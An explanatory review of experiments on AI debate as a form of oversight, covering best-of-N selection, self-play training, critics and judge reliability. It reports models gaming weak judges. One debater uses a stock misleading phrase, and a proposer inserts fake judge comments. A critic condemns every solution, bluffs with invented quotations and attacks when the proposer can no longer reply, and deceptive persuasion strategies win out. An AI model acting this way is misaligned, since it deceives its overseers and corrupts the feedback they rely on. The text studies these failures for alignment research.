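A few experiments on open tasks have made particular debaters more skilled by selecting their arguments. Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which participants chose their own positions and could both be wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, largely because judges tended to endorse a plausible argument even when neither participant was right. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than consultancy, which is weak evidence that skill can matter on an open task.

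Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a more systematic test. For each of 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker model judged each pairing of solution and critique. The researchers could then calculate which solution best-of-N would select, and make either the proposer or the critic more persuasive without changing the other. They measured how often the selected solution was correct.

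Without a critic, selecting the programming solutions that the judge liked best led the judge to approve more solutions, but fewer were correct. Adding a critic prevented this drop in correctness. The judge became harder to convince, and the solutions that convinced it were more often correct. A critic had the same protective effect in formal mathematics. For the grid puzzles, selection improved the solutions even without a critic.

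Making the critic stronger had almost no further effect. In all three subjects, the share of correct solutions was nearly the same whether the researchers used an ordinary critique or the most damaging of ten. They could not rule out a small benefit from stronger critics, because the estimates became noisier as selection grew stricter. Most of the measured benefit came from having an opponent at all, rather than from that opponent's skill at persuading the judge.

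The critics were also handicapped because Arcadia Alignment turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, so they had to look for flaws while writing to the judge. A critic often named several flaws that it then realised were not flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Picking the most persuasive of ten such critiques can only do so much to improve a critic's ability to find errors. Training might do more, although in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained debaters on mathematics, convincing the judge of the true solution seemed much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes.

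## Does the truthful side gain when models are trained to win?

So far, training debaters to win has helped the truthful side at most a little. On QuALITY, one experiment found that judges became slightly more accurate as the debaters trained, and an earlier one found no clear change. In mathematics, training with a critic kept the judge about as reliable as at the start, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

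### What training can find that best-of-N can't

Best-of-N uses the same unchanged model for every question, whereas the effects of training accumulate from one batch of debates to the next and carry over to new questions. If each round of training raises the odds of some habit by a fifth, a habit that starts with odds of one in a thousand will reach even odds after 38 rounds.

The habit may be useful, such as quoting more of the story, or it may exploit a weakness in the judge. Ansh Radhakrishnan saw the second kind in early experiments at Anthropic, where the debater learned to open its arguments for incorrect answers with a stock claim that the correct answer might look right at first but a closer look favoured the other one. This claim requires no knowledge of the story and fits any question with two answers. Best-of-N might select it once, but the model would be no more likely to use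 it on the next question. Arcadia Alignment therefore warned that its own best-of-N experiments could not detect "universal judge-hacking", meaning tricks that work on the judge whatever the question.

When a debater argues against a copy of itself, both sides would use any trick it has learned. If the trick helps both sides equally, it would not change the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. That advantage would shrink if the trick helped incorrect answers more, as Radhakrishnan's stock phrase may have done.

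Some evidence suggests that judges' errors carry over between questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems in two ways, rewarding it either for correct answers or for convincing a weaker model acting as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. This gap was much smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge may make the same mistakes on many problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on nearly all problems.

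### Two training experiments on QuALITY

Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment used debaters based on Claude 2, an Anthropic model. One model wrote an argument for each of the two answers without seeing the opposing argument. The judge then gave each answer a score, and the reward for an argument was its own answer's score minus the other's. If the judge put 80% on answer A, the argument for A earned

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.4$$

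and the argument for B lost the same amount. The reward didn't depend on which answer was correct.

After training, the debater won more often than its earlier versions, and best-of-N sampling improved it further. But judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debater's rating. Radhakrishnan plotted the ratings for correct and incorrect assignments separately, which is the most relevant comparison here, but he doesn't discuss whether the gap between them changed. He suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show a trend.

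Training the judge made a clearer difference. In a second version of the experiment, Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debater by showing it the correct answers to the training questions. He then tested the judge at three stages of training on 500 new questions, using the same debaters each time. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, which by the Elo formula means the correct answer's advantage grew from about 170 points to about 220. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first had learned something about reading debates. Training the judge also stopped the stock phrase from being a problem.

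A year later, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found the trend that Radhakrishnan had looked for. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is much smaller than the models in most debate experiments. They first trained it to imitate debates by Michael and colleagues' human debaters and Khan and colleagues' best-of-32 debaters. They then used a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to write the better of two outputs for the same prompt.

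To get these pairs, they had one debater write two versions of each speech and continued the debate from both. A speech's score, $r$, was the judge's average confidence at the end in the answer that the speech defended. The usual method records only which output is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, training the model towards preferring speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ with probability

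$$P(y_0 \succ y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7\,[r(y_0)-r(y_1)]}}$$

If one speech left the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the target was about 80%. If the two confidence levels differed by only two percentage points, the target was about 53%, so small differences had little influence.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained to reproduce human judges' verdicts and confidence. They wanted a judge that was harder to persuade, because an untrained version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They kept the judge fixed while training the debaters and never used the correct answers as a reward.

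The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy in self-play was 4 percentage points higher with the trained debater, a difference far too large to be chance. Judge accuracy in self-play is the truthful side's win rate, so the truthful side did gain, although Arnesen and colleagues don't report win rates by side.

The truthful side gained little compared with how much the debater improved. Accuracy averaged 77% over training. Around that level, 4 percentage points are worth about 40 Elo points of correct-answer advantage, while a win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of about 270 points. The two Elo figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers decided who won by averaging the judge's confidence over both assignments, which makes differences in skill look larger than they would in single debates. Most of what the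 debater learned seems to have helped it argue for either answer.

The gain also extended to harder questions. Accuracy rose with debater skill both on questions the starting model would have answered correctly itself and on those it would have answered incorrectly. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates in the first group and 65.7% in the second.

Training a consultant brought no such benefit. The judge sided with the starting consultant 36% of the time and with the trained one about half the time, but was no more accurate. Since accuracy did not change, the consultant's win rate must have risen by about 14 percentage points for both correct and incorrect answers. This is better than the result in Khan and colleagues, where stronger consultants gained mostly on incorrect answers and made the judge less accurate. The judge here was also less inclined than theirs to agree with whoever was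 speaking.

### How much did rebuttal matter?

Arnesen and colleagues added two versions of consultancy to find out what debate contributed. Their table of results, averaged over training, looks like this:

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
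| Double consultancy | Both consultants' cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both debaters' cases, with replies to each other | 77% |

Most of the nine-point difference between consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing a case for both answers and being able to compare them. Letting the two sides answer each other added at most two points. That gain may have come from the training instead, because all three forms of consultancy used a model trained without an opponent.

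The researchers tested this by training new models for a single turn. A one-turn debate has the same format for the judge as double consultancy, since neither speaker has seen the other's speech, so only the training differs. Judge accuracy started out the same for both models, but in the second half of training it was higher with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, so the second turn, when the debaters rebut each other, seems to have contributed almost nothing.

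Training against an opponent seems to have improved what the model learned, even though the two sides never replied to each other. During debate training, the judge compared each speech with a case for the other answer, and an unsupported claim probably earned less reward next to a well-supported one. Consistent with this, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story at the end of training than at the start, while the consultant quoted about 70% fewer (though this figure was very noisy). By then, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first.

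The debater's training also carried over to a judge that it hadn't trained against. Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o and compared the win rates under the two judges. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Apparently, the consultant had learned partly what worked on its own judge, while the debater had learned something more general.

The rise in quoting suggests that the truthful side gained here for the same reason as with best-of-N, because the debaters got better at presenting evidence from a text the judge couldn't read. It may also help explain why Radhakrishnan saw no trend, since the amount of quoted text in his experiment stayed about the same throughout training. But this explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the debater's starting ability and the number of turns.

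The result on rebuttal agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found for untrained critics. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about those experiments, cautions that rebuttals might still be useful during training, because a model may write a different first speech if its opponent can reply. Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn models are some evidence against this on QuALITY.

### Evolving strategies instead of training weights

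Improving a model's prompt without changing its weights is a method between best-of-N and training. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, gave 35 debating strategies, each a short prompt, to copies of a Qwen 2.5 model. The strategies belonged to seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception, and ranged from using logical deduction to simply lying. In each generation, the strategies competed in a tournament on QuALITY questions, the worse half of each family was discarded, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. After 20 generations, the prompts had accumulated tactics that won across questions, as trained weights would, though a prompt can hold much less.

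Higher-rated strategies also led to more accurate judgments on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. This is weaker evidence for a growing advantage than the correlation suggests, because it comes from the smallest model and only ten questions. One of the seven families of strategies was also deliberately bad. The researchers kept its worst strategies and discarded its best, to check that the tournament ranked good debaters above poor ones. Debaters told to be incoherent will lose and also leave the judge guessing, which would produce a strong correlation even if skill made no difference among competent debaters.

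In the published example from the tournament, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that nobody should optimise for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception. A two-generation lead is too short to show whether the deceptive strategies would have stayed ahead.

The main comparison was between strategies selected for persuasion and strategies selected for helping the judge reach the correct answer. Those selected for persuasion usually lost less accuracy between training questions and new ones, with a difference of up to 14 percentage points, and often did as well or better on the new ones. But the largest differences came from very small sets of questions, where memorising answers is easy. With 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, selecting for truth had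 a slight advantage.

### When the model chooses its own answer

The 2026 training experiments use a proposer and a critic, as Elasky and colleagues did, and no longer assign answers. The proposer earns a reward when the judge accepts its solution, and the critic earns one when the judge rejects it. The proposer is the truthful side if its solution is right; otherwise, the critic is. A proposer can therefore put itself on the truthful side by solving the problem, which a debater with an assigned answer can't do.

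These experiments don't measure a correct-answer advantage, but they measure something related. Suppose the judge accepts a right solution with probability $s$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A proposer that is right with probability $a$ then wins with probability

$$a\,s+(1-a)\,f = f + a\,(s-f)$$

The proposer wins with probability $s$ when its solution is correct and $f$ when it is wrong, so being right raises its chance of winning by $s-f$. This difference resembles the correct-answer advantage, which also compares how a debater does with correct and incorrect answers. As long as the difference is positive, the proposer has a reason to solve problems correctly. But it can also win more often by raising $f$ through judge hacking, which means getting the judge to accept wrong solutions.

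The judge can become much less accurate while the proposer keeps improving. Imagine a proposer that is right 80% of the time and a judge that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The judge's verdict is correct 86% of the time. If the critic then learns to make the judge so cautious that it accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the judge is correct 43% of the time. But a right solution is six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training would still push the proposer towards right solutions.

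Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments also used this format. On average, a more persuasive critic added almost nothing, but the effect varied between problems. On five of ten programming problems, the most damaging critiques improved the choice of solution because they contained an input on which the program would fail. On another, even the best of ten critiques contained no such input, and selecting the most damaging one made the result worse.

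Selecting for persuasion can reward a critique that contains a mistake, as one of the published critiques shows. The program being judged uses a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gives 6, so the formula appears to be correct, and the judge gives the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gives 4 as evidence that the formula is wrong, and the judge's estimate drops to zero. The true value is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting to the other takes four more on average. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, but both critiques contained an error, and the more persuasive one was simply the one whose wrong value disagreed with the formula.

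In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the harshest one, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. Extra critiques apparently helped mainly by making the judge's scores less noisy. Replies from the proposer raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it in formal mathematics. There, letting the proposer think longer helped more than a debate of the same length.

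### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

In an experiment published in July 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. Both were copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was a much weaker Llama model with 8 billion. For comparison, the researchers also trained one proposer without a critic and another rewarded for correct answers.

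The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers, as the researchers had hoped. With a copy of the Qwen model as judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

Meanwhile, in the longer form of the debate, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to call the solution correct in its first message and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

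The proposer was usually right, but the judge increasingly sided against it, so the truthful side lost more and more often. The researchers blamed the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reward for agreeing with a correct solution. They also warned against reading much into the gain in accuracy, because it came from a single random seed and they had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison. In an October 2026 survey of the field, Carro and colleagues called preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge.

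### A judge that stayed reliable

The Google DeepMind team's experiment, published in August 2026, had a better outcome. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model as both proposer and critic on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about two thirds of these problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

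To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts match the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=(s-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-a)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $a$, $s$ and $f$ are defined as before, and $q$ is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. The score is the proposer's gain from being right, adjusted for how often solutions are right and how often the judge accepts them. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores 0. In the invented example above, the judge's score falls from 0.58 to 0.23 when the critic learns to make the judge reject more solutions.

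Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and sometimes claimed a problem was flawed. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

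| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, and the researchers consider it less important than accuracy not falling afterwards. They used an answer key to find the peaks. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training and would probably go past the peak.

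The comparison isn't quite even. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter when they added a critic, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning alone would delay judge hacking, which may explain part of the difference. It less easily explains why the proposer's specific tricks were missing late in training.

The researchers played versions of the proposer and critic from different stages of training against each other and found that the proposer kept improving for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%. The judge's reliability held steady over that period, though it should have risen if skill had favoured the truthful side. This suggests that the advantage of being right was roughly constant. That is a good result compared with training without a critic, but Khan and colleagues found that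 the advantage grew on QuALITY.

Letting the proposer reply to the critic mattered more here when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Its reliability then fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic. The reply made no difference in preliminary tests with the normal judge.

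The transcripts from the handicapped judge fall short of what the 2018 theory would lead one to hope for. The critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer responded with accusations and text in capital letters. After these exchanges, the judge still went back to checking the mathematics.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

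In the Google DeepMind team's first attempts, critiques had no length limit. They grew longer, the judge tended to believe longer critiques, and soon the critic won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy collapsed, according to the team's post about the experiment. In the formula above, $s$ and $f$ had both fallen close to zero, so the proposer lost whether it was right or wrong, and training gave it little incentive to be right. The main runs therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. The researchers think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

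The critic also has the advantage of moving second. It can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer must write something that will withstand any attack. The limit offsets this, but at a cost, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. It didn't make the critic honest either. One version of its prompt told it to confirm right solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it almost never conceded, and it behaved the same way as a critic whose prompt simply told it to attack. (Training also overrode prompts telling the proposer to give wrong answers.)

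The team accepts a dishonest critic in principle, because developers would use only the proposer's first answer after training. The post compares the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. On this view, the truthful side doesn't have to win every debate, as long as being right earns more reward than being wrong.

The July and August experiments therefore agree more than their main results suggest, since the critic came to dominate both when it could write at length. In July each message could run to 768 tokens, roughly four times the longest limit in August, and in the longer debates the critic also spoke last. The Google DeepMind team emphasises another difference, that the Qwen model could already solve most of the July problems. When solutions are usually right, a critic has few real errors to point out, so its main way to win is to exploit the judge.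 The July judge was also weaker. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was enough, but in preliminary tests by the Google DeepMind team, training the proposer against a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic at all. Best-of-N may be too weak to exploit a fixed critic and judge together, whereas long training can find outputs that get past both.

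### Convincing the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training. To find out whether the critic could have learned more, the Google DeepMind team froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to label solutions to new problems as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could recognise many wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge that they were wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to abandon its first assessment.

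By contrast, a critic with no word limit had quickly learned to win almost every debate, whether the solution was right or wrong. If exploiting the judge is easier to learn than convincing it of the truth, longer training will tend to reduce the truthful side's advantage unless the rules prevent it. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, because a critic rewarded for correct verdicts must also defend right solutions, which an ordinary critic never has to do, and its opponent wasn't learning. The judge was frozen too, so the experiment can't show whether a judge trained to read debates, as Radhakrishnan's was, would have been easier to convince.

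## Does the false side lose because it is false or because the model does not believe it?

The false side probably loses for both reasons. Models seem to argue less effectively for answers they reject. But in one set of debates about stories, the truthful side won most of the time even when the model would have chosen the wrong answer.

Developers train most language models to be honest before anyone uses them as debaters. A model may therefore argue half-heartedly, or give up, when it has to defend an answer it takes to be wrong. Stronger models recognise the correct answer more often, so they argue against their own belief more often when they are on the false side. The correct-answer advantage could then widen with skill even if true answers were no easier to defend than false ones. ("Belief" here means only the answer a model gives when someone asks it directly.)

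### How belief alone could produce the trend

Suppose that truth makes no difference. In self-play, the copy defending the answer the model believes wins 80% of the time, whether that answer is correct or not. If the model believes the correct answer on a share $k$ of the questions, then

$$\text{judge accuracy}=0.8\,k+0.2\,(1-k)$$

Judge accuracy would be 56% with a weak model that gets 60% of the questions right, and 77% with a strong model that gets 95% right. The correct-answer advantage would grow from about 40 to 210 Elo points. The larger advantage is close to that of the best debaters with the model judge on QuALITY, even though being true gives an answer no advantage of its own in this example.

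An advantage that comes from the model's beliefs would still be somewhat useful, because a strong model's beliefs are often right. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped the judges where the critic was better at recognising right solutions. But the judge would also inherit the model's mistakes, and the advantage would last only as long as the model stayed honest. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters had a propensity for honesty, and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

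### Debaters that concede

Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, even when the prompt told them not to. Debaters conceded much less often on the truthful side, so concessions raised judge accuracy and made debate look more effective than it was. If a model conceded every time it had the wrong answer, the judge would be 100% accurate, but that wouldn't help on questions where the model didn't know which answer was wrong.

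In one trial, the researchers gave the false side its own prompt with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy improved, usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong. They therefore used the same prompt for both sides and chose between prompts by Elo rating instead of judge accuracy, since conceding lowers a debater's rating.

Several prompt changes reduced concessions. The researchers inserted a message, written as if by the model, confirming which answer it had to defend. This helped Claude 2.1 in particular. When debaters revised a draft after criticism, the prompt repeated the assigned answer and allowed them to ignore any criticism that would undermine their case. Small changes in wording could also increase concessions, and one edit to the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Claude 2.1 also occasionally refused, on ethical grounds, to improve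 an argument.

On general knowledge and mathematics questions, prompting didn't solve the problem. Debaters struggled to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and often conceded or pointed out errors they had put in themselves. QuALITY was easier because the stories are long and the researchers used the most tempting wrong answer, so debaters arguing for it could find real quotes that seemed to support it. This makes honesty training a larger concern on open tasks, where Kenton and colleagues found that all their debaters did better with correct answers, and they mention the same concern about those debaters.

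Outright concessions probably explain little of the QuALITY result. If the false side conceded in 3% of debates, and the judge would otherwise have been right in 76% of them, the concessions would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. A reluctant debater could also hold back in subtler ways, such as choosing weaker quotes.

Best-of-N gives some evidence about this subtler kind of reluctance because it discards half-hearted arguments without changing what the model believes. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the scoring model's ratings varied much more among 16 arguments for a wrong answer than among 16 for a correct one, so selection could improve the false side more. If reluctance were the main source of the truthful side's advantage, best-of-N should have reduced that advantage. Selection did help the false side more in consultancy, but in debate the truthful side's advantage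 grew. The test isn't conclusive, since selection can't help much if all 16 arguments are half-hearted.

Human debaters offer another comparison because they haven't had a language model's honesty training. Those in Michael and colleagues' experiment were willing and able to mislead, but the truthful side still won 84% of their debates. This supports the idea that the truthful side has an advantage even without honesty training, but it provides little evidence about whether that advantage grows with debaters' skill.

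Researchers still have to work around honesty training in newer models. In their 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues worried that the two sides would drift towards the same position and just word it differently, so they required each debater to stay consistent with a broader claim. For example, a debater defending a false statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed.

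### Skill and knowledge often rise together

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, ran a small experiment with five debaters on 100 school mathematics questions. Two of the debaters had a calculator, which the judge, GPT-4o mini, lacked. The truthful side's advantage was larger with more persuasive debaters, as Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY.

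Belief could explain this result too. A calculator makes a debater better at arguing about arithmetic, but also more likely to know which answer is correct. In a separate check on similar problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Such a model would nearly always argue against its own belief when assigned the false side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind assume models can simulate dishonest behaviour "reasonably well".

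### Belief on questions with no correct answer

The 2018 argument for debate is about lying, but a debater that believes a wrong answer isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) make this point in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, and study belief separately from truth by using questions with no agreed answer.

The researchers started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist must decide whether to keep working on an invention after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated one another from both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

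All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own beliefs, but the size of this gap didn't follow overall skill. When the second speaker could see the first one's argument, the gap was fairly small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest. GPT-4o had almost the same overall rating as Gemini (−60 against −54) but did much worse when arguing against its belief. Four models can't establish a trend, but these results give no sign that reluctance grows with skill. (It needn't grow for belief to widen the correct-answer advantage. In the invented example above, only the model's knowledge changed.)

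The judge's own opinions may account for much of the gap. In simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same answer, whichever models were arguing. Most models would probably also agree on some of the dilemmas, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe. If the debaters and the judge agreed on such questions, models would win more often when defending their beliefs even if belief had no effect on how well they argued. A fairer test would compare two models defending the same answer, one that believed it and one that didn't.

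A second measure gave the opposite result. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments that a debater model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people. An unpopular position may also need more explanation. Either way, the models don't seem to have put less effort into arguing against their beliefs, which makes it more likely that the judge's opinions decided many debates.

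The models also often chose to argue against their own beliefs when the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with them. Without such a description, they rarely did. Models may be more reluctant to argue for factual errors than for moral positions they don't hold, so these results can't show how much belief matters on a question with a correct answer.

### When the model believes the wrong answer

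Kenton and colleagues' open debate is a partial test on questions with correct answers. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model gives when asked directly, and its opponent defends the other answer. As with open consultancy, the researchers reused existing transcripts, in this case of debates between two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and identified which copy had defended the model's own answer. That answer was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of open text questions and 71% of questions with images. On the rest, the false side defended what the model believed.

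If only belief mattered, the protagonist would win equally often whether it was right or wrong, and if only truth mattered, judges would be equally accurate in both cases. The results fell between these extremes, with judges more accurate when the protagonist was right, but by a smaller margin than in open consultancy.

Without an opponent, right and wrong answers were about equally convincing. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less likely to side with a model that was right and much less likely to side with a model that was wrong. These models were all defending their own answers, so belief alone can't explain why being right helped.

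The lower accuracy when the protagonist was wrong is harder to interpret, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be more difficult. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why judges did worse when a consultant chose a wrong answer than when it was assigned one. The truthful side may also have struggled on these questions, and on open tasks the judge may have made the same mistake as the protagonist. Difficulty, rather than belief, could therefore explain some or all of the drop in accuracy. The samples were also small, since out of 128 questions per task, the model chose the wrong answer on about 46 with hidden text, 102 with open text and 37 with images. A single direct answer is a weak measure of belief too, because the model may have been guessing.

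Arnesen, Rein and Michael's training experiment on QuALITY gives clearer figures. The first two rows of the table show the results we would expect if only belief or only truth mattered, given the accuracy on questions the starting model would have answered correctly.

| | Model would answer correctly | Model would answer incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Only belief matters | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| Only truth matters | 82.5% | 82.5% |
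| Observed | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The observed result is much closer to what we would expect if only truth mattered. If the effects of truth and belief add up, truth raised accuracy by at least 24 percentage points above chance, and belief moved it by at most about 8 points in either direction. Question difficulty could account for some or all of those 8 points. Accuracy rose with debater skill on both groups of questions, which is the best evidence so far that belief isn't the only reason for the widening advantage, but this evidence comes from a single small model and from debates in which the judge could trust the quotes. Training may also have changed what the debaters believed.

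### Prompting models to mislead

In one set of runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind told the proposer to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. At first its accuracy was much lower than usual. Its solutions contained unexplained leaps, and it sometimes mentioned that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. Training it to win brought its peak accuracy back to about the usual level, and its solutions became similar to those of a proposer with the normal prompt. The researchers think it was easier to win by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem.

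Another version of the experiment used a weakened judge and a prompt that told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Early in training, the critic often missed obvious errors or accepted plainly flawed mathematics. Later it invented errors and bluffed, and the judge often believed it. Training didn't correct this. The judge's verdicts were less reliable than with the normal prompts, but the proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

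These runs show that a reward for winning can override an instruction to give a wrong answer. Because the proposer could still solve the problem and argue for the correct answer, the runs don't measure how well a model could defend a false answer if it kept to it.

A prompt is also a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge. The model still had its earlier honesty training, and the proposer only had to learn to ignore one instruction. A model that had learned to deceive through training might be better at hiding it and harder to correct. The researchers leave testing such a model to future work.

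### An experiment that would separate truth from belief

Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both suggest using "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless. The most informative comparison would use several sizes of one model, each with and without honesty training. If honesty training produced the trend, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer would grow with debating skill in the honesty-trained versions but stay about the same in the helpful-only ones.

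The researchers would also need to measure beliefs before the debates by asking each question several times in different words, as Carro and colleagues did. They could then compare two equally skilled debaters, one that believed an answer and one that didn't, by having each defend that answer against the same opponent. Because both would defend the same answer to the same question, difficulty couldn't explain any difference in their results. Repeating this with correct and incorrect answers would show how much truth helps when belief is held constant, and whether it helps more as debaters become stronger.

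This experiment would be difficult with strong models, because they seldom believe the wrong answer to a question that researchers can score. A model that is right 95% of the time would provide only 20 useful cases in 400 questions. Helpful-only models might also be worse at defending false answers for reasons other than reluctance. Their training text may contain better arguments for true claims, for example, and they may have had little practice arguing for false ones. Training both versions to win debates before comparing them would at least give them that practice.

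## What happens when the judge is weaker or easily misled?

The correct-answer advantage depends on the judge as well as the debater, because researchers calculate it from the judge's verdicts. Weaker model judges benefited less from the same QuALITY debates than a stronger one did, and style as well as evidence can sway people. Both findings suggest ways the advantage could shrink as debaters improve, but no experiment has tested this by having people judge debaters of many different strengths.

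### The same debates in front of three judges

GPT-4-Turbo judged the original tournament on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three judges mostly agreed on which debaters were better, but the weaker judges' verdicts were closer to an even split. The table shows how often each judge sided with the stronger debater in four of the 40 pairings.

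| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 86.5% | 78.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 81.9% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, plain | Claude 2.1, plain | 58.2% | 60.7% | 57.8% |

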